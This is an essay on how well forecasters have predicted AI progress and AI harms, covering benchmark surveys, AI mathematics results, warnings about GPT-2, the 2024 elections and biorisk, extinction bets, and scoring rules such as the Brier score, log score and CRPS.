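| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score as the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
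| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and especially Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents argued that AI companies would train hard for SWE-bench Verified because it was a popular way to advertise new models. Epoch AI thinks their arguments were broadly right and isn't sure why scores didn't end up nearer to 90%.

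The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, looks more accurate than it was because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported a score of about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast from respondents who answered before the announcement was about 30 percentage points below the final result, and o3 had already passed that median by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high.

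Some of the error on Cybench may have come from out-of-date information. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue question also used an out-of-date figure. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting point of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out, however, that tripling the correct starting point would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

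The survey also had questions about danger, based on the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance that the level for models acting autonomously would, and both rose. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a rise in the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI graded this rise as having happened too, because models had started to give meaningful help to people without expertise. This grade is less certain than the others because OpenAI changed its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues had expected to mark the question as ambiguous.

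These respondents also overestimated how much other people would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Between 111 and 149 people, depending on the question, also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell inside 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. These ranges were much better than those the researchers gave in 2022. However, everyone answering a question faced the same outcome, so the figures describe seven results rather than hundreds of separate tests.

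People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results no more accurately than people who expected them later. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing human workers, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't show which long-range date is right.

### Forecasts for 2026

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would essentially master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The best score on FrontierMath reached 94% in September 2026.

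In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) used this score and others to compare 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined the LEAP panel and expected faster progress than most of its members, but he forecast only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

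Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, a scenario many readers thought wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

Forecasts made only a few months ahead have also been too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long they take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, when the best result was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked its panel what it would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes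 that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which looked on track in October.

Todd's timing makes forecasts that are too low easier to catch. The best score on a test can only go up, so a forecast for December that is too low can be proven wrong in July, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the end of the year. Todd gives the example of his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. The timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it probably makes his October tally overstate how one-sided the errors were.

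Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' two figures imply about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

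The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported one widely repeated LEAP result. It wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario was closest to reality. Someone could be almost certain that 23% of the panel will pick a scenario and still think it very unlikely to be right. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

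### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest recorded forecasting error is in mathematics. At the end of 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed AI researchers, this time 1,580. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open math problem was about 2054. He gives the Millennium Prize Problems as an example of such problems. These are seven problems chosen in 2000, each with a prize of a million dollars.

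In 2025, the LEAP panel was asked a slightly easier question and gave a 60% chance that AI would at least substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or higher, and another quarter gave 30% or lower. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, still put the chance of AI solving one that year at 5%.

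By then AI had already started on other famous problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes both results. In September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

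The researchers' median date was therefore about 28 years too late, which became clear less than two years after they gave it. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 people. These forecasters may still avoid a bad score, because the question requires an AI operating independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd notes that formal validation of the September solution could take several years, so the question could resolve long after mathematicians have accepted the result.

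Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this. He made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, so nobody can score his claim exactly, but "pure fantasy" is hard to read as more than a few percent. His claim deserves to be remembered alongside Simon's chess date. One wrong forecast about mathematics doesn't show that Marcus's other criticisms of AI are wrong, just as Simon's early date didn't show that computers would never win at chess.

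### Forecasts that were too fast, and slow ones that held

Company leaders have made the clearest too-early predictions of recent years. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that as missed, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 came true, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Todd judges the leaders less harshly, and thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

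Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and counts this among his better predictions. It is too early to score the LEAP experts' forecast that white-collar employment will grow 2% by 2030, or the May 2025 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

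The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sums up this pattern by saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue doesn't fit this well, since customers started paying for AI much sooner than even bullish forecasters expected. An ordinary economy in 2026 is also weak evidence for long timelines, because someone who expects AI to transform work in 2032 would have predicted roughly the same GDP for 2026 as someone who expects it never to.

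### Why good forecasters do worse on AI

Alexander writes that AI forecasters underestimate AI progress just as humans do, even though they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on a test covering many subjects. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters up to mid-2025, but the bots have improved since then. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander recalls that people who simply extended the trend had expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, which was about right.

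Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem. Their case is reasonable, since a single surprise about the pace of AI can make a good forecaster look bad on a dozen related questions. The older Metaculus data is also ambiguous. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions in the comparison, but the AI questions may just have been harder. However, bad luck is a less convincing explanation when forecasters miss in the same direction in 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2026.

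Sudden jumps in ability are another possible cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. The effect of o3 on the FrontierMath forecasts shows how much one announcement can matter. But if jumps were the only cause, forecasters who knew about them would sometimes expect one that didn't come, so they would overestimate progress as well as underestimate it.

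Alexander suggests that many AI researchers had no real model and gave a number of years that sounded sensible. They would say "about six years" for a task that seemed hard but not impossible, whenever they were asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between staying on the same date and staying the same number of years away. This would explain why the same habit produced forecasts that looked very good in 2016 and very bad in 2022. The explanation is less convincing for superforecasters, who earned their reputation through scored forecasts.

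Forecasters may have underestimated AI progress because they expected little change, a habit that works well in most subjects. In the 2022 tournament, the rule that assumed no change at all beat the typical individual. A forecaster who has learned this habit from hundreds of questions about elections and wars will expect too little change in a field that moves quickly. AI systems that learn to forecast from the same kinds of questions could pick up the same habit, though nobody has yet shown that this causes their errors.

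Todd gives two specific reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. He now thinks that when a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

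Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on how the trend is extrapolated. The best score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of about 39 points in 13 months. If it had kept gaining points at that rate, it would have reached about 67% by September 2026. The actual score was 94%. A better method extrapolates the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The odds rose about 34-fold over those 13 months, and growth at the same rate would have brought the score to about 89%.

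The calculation is easy to do in hindsight, and it would have given wrong forecasts on other benchmarks. Respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to make the usual quick climb towards a perfect score forecast too high, as did people who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after seeing o3. By late 2025 Todd had corrected both of his mistakes, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

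## Dated warnings of harm from AI

A forecast of what AI will be able to do is different from a warning about the harm it will cause. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and he also warned, without giving a date, that such AI could be dangerous. If smarter-than-human AI exists in 2030 and has harmed nobody, his forecast will have come true, but his warning will still be unresolved.

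Most well-known warnings about AI are undated. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no date. An open letter the same year asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models but did not predict when a disaster would happen. A writer who supports work on AI safety later asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the writer's views.

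Several groups have asked governments to regulate models above a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since passed some of those limits without disaster, and critics sometimes count the proposals as failed predictions. The limits may have been too low, but proposing a limit doesn't mean predicting that every model above it will cause a disaster. Dario Amodei's warning about unemployment is unusual because it specifies both how high unemployment could rise and a deadline, 2030.

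### Nanotechnology by 2010

Some of the clearest dated warnings of catastrophe came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute that became MIRI and did more than almost anyone to spread concern about AI. His first warnings were about nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with a median of 2012, then moved the median to 2010 or earlier. He expected war to follow quickly and, if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world. Elsewhere that year he dated "nanowar" to before 2015.

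No such technology existed by 2020. Yudkowsky had given that outcome at most a 5% chance, so his forecast missed badly. His plan also called for finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, in time to prevent the war. Those dates shouldn't count as failed predictions, because he described them as a target and said they weren't the most likely ones. But in 2001 he did predict that his own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

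In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used these examples to argue that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it a lot. By then, Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology warning was similar, since in both cases Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon bring doom. Garfinkel admitted that he had chosen bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better.

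Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was only about 20 in 1999, that he had publicly disowned everything he wrote up to 2001, and that the 2001 text called its dates "only a guess" that depended on funding. Others answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Both sides have a point, but a mistake at 20 is weak evidence about someone's judgement at 42, and weaker still if the person has worked out what went wrong.

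Yudkowsky's explanation is only partly convincing. In a later dialogue he excused his younger self for not giving a spread of probabilities by saying that almost nobody did so in 1999. But *The Plan to Singularity* gives a median and two ranges, and the ranges were much too narrow. He has since said that naming particular years harms clear thinking and has mostly refused to do it, so there are few later dates to compare with the early ones.

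### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, lists ways people could misuse systems like GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and automating abusive or fake posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The announcement doesn't mention catastrophe or give a date for any harm, although many people remember it as a declaration that a harmless text generator was too dangerous for the world.

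News reports were more dramatic. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a model so good at generating fake news that OpenAI had decided not to release it. When the full version came out that November, The Verge's headline was *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). The words "too dangerous" don't appear in the February announcement. OpenAI deserves some of the blame, though, because withholding a model makes a stronger impression than any caveat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's release strategy at the time and warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky.

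OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps allowed time to study risks and benefits. In August OpenAI (2019) wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind, so the full release wasn't an admission of error. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it couldn't know about every threat.

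A warning is a false alarm if the harm doesn't come within the period it covers. OpenAI gave no period, so its warning can't be graded as a dated prediction. The caution about GPT-2 itself now looks excessive, although the November finding was mostly about the smaller versions, because the full one had only just been released. The concern about later systems was sound, since scammers and propagandists have used much better models for the purposes OpenAI listed.

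### The 2024 elections

Warnings about elections come with a date. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators that AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people was a significant concern, given the election due the following year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI and the number of upcoming elections. Neither warning included a level of deception, or an effect on a result, that would prove it right.

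People did use AI to deceive voters in 2024, but not on the scale many people had feared. Two days before New Hampshire's primary that January, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. US regulators later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers sceptical of AI hype, also found little to support the worst fears. They judged that half of the 78 political deepfakes they examined weren't meant to deceive anyone.

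A warning that someone would try this in 2024 was therefore correct. There is no good evidence for the stronger warning that AI would decide a major election, though an effect of a few thousand votes would be very hard to detect, and precautions may have prevented some of the harm. When a warning has no resolution criteria, people on either side can choose the version of it that suits them.

### A biological threshold crossed early

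Forecasts about biological weapons have been more precise. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

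Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so most participants' dates were more than five years too late. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

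The forecast of harm itself is much harder to grade. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, someone who said 0.3% will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and someone who said 1.5% will have given it 98.5%, so the result will barely favour either. Even ten years without an epidemic would be unsurprising, with a 97% chance if the yearly risk is 0.3% and an 86% chance if it is 1.5%.

### Why survivors see only the failures

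People can check a forecast about an epidemic or an election whether it turns out right or wrong. They can check a prediction of human extinction by 2030 only if it turns out wrong, because otherwise nobody would be left to check it. Every prediction of extinction that anyone has graded was therefore wrong, and this would be true however good the forecasters were.

People can't tell a good forecaster of extinction from a bad one just by counting the years they have survived. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the risk of extinction at 20% in each of five decades. Humanity then has about a 33% chance of surviving all five. If it does, the record will contain five warnings and no extinction, the same as if the forecaster had given those warnings when there was no danger. The survivors might reasonably take fifty safe years as a sign that the risk was below 20%, though philosophers disagree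 about how much people can infer from their own survival.

Overconfidence in such a warning is still an error. If someone says extinction is certain by a given date and people are still alive afterwards, the claim was false, but their survival is only weak evidence against a warning that gave extinction a 20% chance.

### Betting on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the worry about AI fanciful, bet Yudkowsky that AI outside human control won't end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, since Yudkowsky couldn't collect after an extinction. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he loses. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the full terms, under which Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

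Whether getting $100 now and paying $200 in 13 years is a good deal for Yudkowsky depends on the interest he can earn as well as the chance of extinction. With no return after inflation, he would break even at a 50% chance of extinction. At 2% a year after inflation, he would break even at about 35%. At about 5.5%, the $100 would double in 13 years, so he would break even with no chance of extinction. Caplan calls the bet primarily one that real interest rates will stay below that level.

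Extinction would also cancel an ordinary loan, so someone who wants money before the end of the world should borrow from whoever charges least, whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or 95%. If the bank charges more than Caplan, accepting Caplan's money shows very little about how likely the borrower thinks extinction is.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Doubling the money in less than four years amounts to interest of more than 18% a year, so anyone who can borrow at a lower rate would do better with a loan, whatever they believe. People may accept for other reasons. In a similar €10,000 bet in 2024, the pessimist had the money sent to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and said his main motive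 was to show he was serious.

Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to anyone almost certain of extinction by 2030, but a much weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 20%, because that person would probably have to repay the money.

If people are alive in 2030, Caplan will collect on his bet with Yudkowsky, and the result will count against those who thought extinction by then was likely. It won't show whether Caplan was right to call the danger fanciful, because someone who expected a 30% chance of extinction by 2050 would also have predicted that most of us would be alive in 2030. The bet can also only hurt Yudkowsky's credibility, because no one would be alive to see him win.

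### Grading earlier signs

Forecasters can instead predict events that should come before the harm. They need to name an event and a date, and say in advance how much the event would change their estimate of the risk. The virology study did this, and the event happened early. By the median expert's figures, the estimated risk for 2028 should then have risen fivefold.

A sign may have little to do with the harm it is meant to warn of. The nonprofit Active Site tested this by giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 27% with AI and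 12% without it. The actual results were 5.2% with AI (about four people) and 6.6% without it (about five). Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without it.

With so few successes, the experiment can't rule out that AI gave modest help, and today's models are much stronger. But it shows that a model can match top virologists on a test without making novices much better in a laboratory. The forecasters apparently made the same distinction. They answered after o3 had passed the virology test, yet their median risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they learned the experiment's results. This doesn't prove that the earlier experts' 1.5% was wrong, because the two groups were mostly different people and answered slightly different questions.

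Laboratory trials are a better sign than written tests because they are closer to the harm. The same forecasters said that if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. Such a trial would leave out much of what an attacker has to do, but there would at least be an agreed way to interpret its result before anyone saw it.

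Signs are less useful to people who think the danger will come suddenly. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite itself. He suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week. If he is right, the years before the catastrophe could look almost normal. But those years could still provide evidence, because his scenario implies that a dangerous AI wouldn't need much computing power. Garfinkel counts the huge amounts of computing power and data behind modern AI as evidence against the scenario. Yudkowsky's defenders still expect a sudden jump, and they can do so indefinitely because he gave neither a date nor a limit on computing power.

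## Scoring probabilities and arrival dates

The simplest way to grade forecasters is to count how many of their predictions came true, but this rewards them for making safe predictions. In 1884 John Finley, of the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the country. He said he was right 96.6% of the time. A critic named Gilbert replied that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always said "no tornado".

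Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, analyzes Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts. Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred and raised 72 false alarms. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct more often but given no warning of any tornado. Stephenson finds that Finley had real skill, since the odds that he had forecast a tornado were about 45 times as high when one occurred as when none did.

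Many predictions about AI are safe too. Someone who predicted every December from 1956 that human-level AI wouldn't arrive in the coming year would have an excellent record without knowing anything about computers. So would someone who predicted every year that the best score on some AI test would rise.

Counting hits also ignores how confident the forecaster was. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened would take confidence into account, but it would reward them for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a fair die. Someone who gives a six its true chance of about 17% scores 0.17 if it comes up and 0.83 if it doesn't, an average of 0.72. Someone who says 5% scores 0.80 on average.

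### The Brier score

Weather forecasters had this problem long before anyone scored predictions about AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that wouldn't tempt them into "playing the system" by forecasting something they didn't believe. For a yes-or-no question, the modern Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. (Brier's own version added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.)

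A short calculation proves that honesty is the best policy under this score. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore:

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as:

> (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

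The forecaster can change only q. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when forecasters report what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish proper rules from strictly proper ones, under which any answer except the honest one worsens the expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. Counting hits is proper but not strictly so, because a forecaster who believes 60% has the same expected score if they say 99%.

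### The log score

The other common choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so people often flip the sign, which makes lower scores better, and call it log loss. It is strictly proper too. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which falls as q rises to p and increases after that.

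Suppose two people forecast an event, one at 90% and the other at 60%, and it doesn't happen. Both are wrong in a hit count, but their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36, and their log losses are 2.30 and 0.92. The table compares these forecasts with others.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
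| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, being wrong at 99.9% is hardly worse than being wrong at 99%. The log loss keeps growing as confidence in the wrong answer approaches 100%, and someone who was certain and wrong has an infinite loss that no later success can offset. Metaculus avoids this by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

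Gneiting and Raftery explain the choice between the Brier score and the log score in terms of many readers, each of whom will take a precaution if the forecast exceeds their own threshold. That threshold depends on what the precaution costs and how much loss it would prevent. The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 100% equal weight, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 or 100%. The log score therefore suits warnings of disaster, where the difference between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance could determine whether a government should act.

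When graders make mistakes, the log score can reward forecasters for understating what they know. Suppose graders get 1% of questions wrong and a forecaster is always right. Saying 99.9% every time gives an average log loss of about 0.070, while saying 99% lowers it to 0.056. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions, and recommends reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

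Calibration alone can favour the less useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else about 0.5%, and one of the five wins. The second forecaster's calibration looks worse, because one in five of the "10%" claims came true, but the forecast was much more informative. It also has a better Brier score, where lower is better. Summed over all 100 cardinals, the score is 0.99 for the first forecaster and 0.85 for the second.

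Both scores need a stated probability, so neither works directly on a claim that AI "could" do something. A conditional forecast is void if its condition isn't met, and it gets no score.

### Scoring an arrival date

Someone who forecasts when an event will happen is answering many yes-or-no questions, one for each possible deadline. A grader can calculate a Brier score for each deadline and add up the scores. The table shows this calculation with yearly deadlines for an event that happens in 2029. One forecaster spread the probability evenly over 2027 to 2030, and the other was certain the event would happen in 2028.

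| Deadline | Had it happened? | Spread forecast | Brier score | Certain of 2028 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No | 25% | 0.0625 | 0% | 0 |
| End of 2028 | No | 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |
| End of 2029 | Yes | 75% | 0.0625 | 100% | 0 |
| End of 2030 | Yes | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.375 | | 1 |

When the grader adds up the scores over every moment instead of once a year, the total is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it has the same units as the quantity being forecast, in this case years. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the event. Simon's chess prediction would score about 30 years if read as a fixed date ten years ahead. Hut didn't mean his remark that Go might take a hundred years as a firm date, but if he had, it would score about 81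 years.

The log score also works for dates. It uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the year the event happened. In the example, the spread forecast gave 2029 a 25% chance, for a log loss of 1.39, while the forecaster who was certain of 2028 has an infinite loss. The log score gives no credit for probability placed on the year next to the right one. Some statisticians think that is correct, because only the probability of what happened should matter. Atmospheric scientists have argued for giving credit for near misses, as the CRPS does. The CRPS seems more sensible for AI dates, because being off by one year is a much smaller error than being off by thirty.

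A simpler method is to pick one day and score the probability each forecast gave to the event having happened by then. In March 2023, Levermore (2023) did this for the 2016 survey of AI researchers, using its predictions for narrow tasks. Levermore judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had arrived. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse, at 0.26, if they had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor. Rescoring with shifted dates is a useful check on whether a set of forecasts leans early or late. However, giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so the experts did only modestly better than someone who knew nothing. Levermore also looked only at what AI developers had shown publicly.

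### When the event hasn't happened yet

Most forecasts of human-level AI are still unresolved. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they call such data "right-censored". Leaving out the unresolved cases would skew the results, because the resolved ones are those that happened soonest. Treating the unresolved events as if they happened today would penalise people who correctly expected them later.

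Some of the standard medical solutions use scores that aren't proper, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can expect to score worse than one who has them wrong. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved this for several widely used scores for unfinished waits, including one version of the CRPS, in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, describe a cleaner approach, which is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the evidence. Everything after today becomes a single outcome, "not yet". If the forecaster gave probability F to the event happening by today, the log loss for that outcome is −ln(1 − F). For the CRPS, the grader adds up scores only for the deadlines that have passed. The event hadn't happened by any of them,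 so each score is the square of the probability the forecaster gave to it happening by then.

Two forecasters who agreed about every year so far get the same score, even if one expects the event next year and the other expects it in 2200. No scoring rule can fix this, because their forecasts differ only about years that haven't happened yet.

The grading date should also be independent of when the predicted event happens. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) shows that the log loss for unfinished waits is strictly proper if this condition holds. A journalist who grades old forecasts the week after a breakthrough violates it, because the breakthrough determined the grading date.

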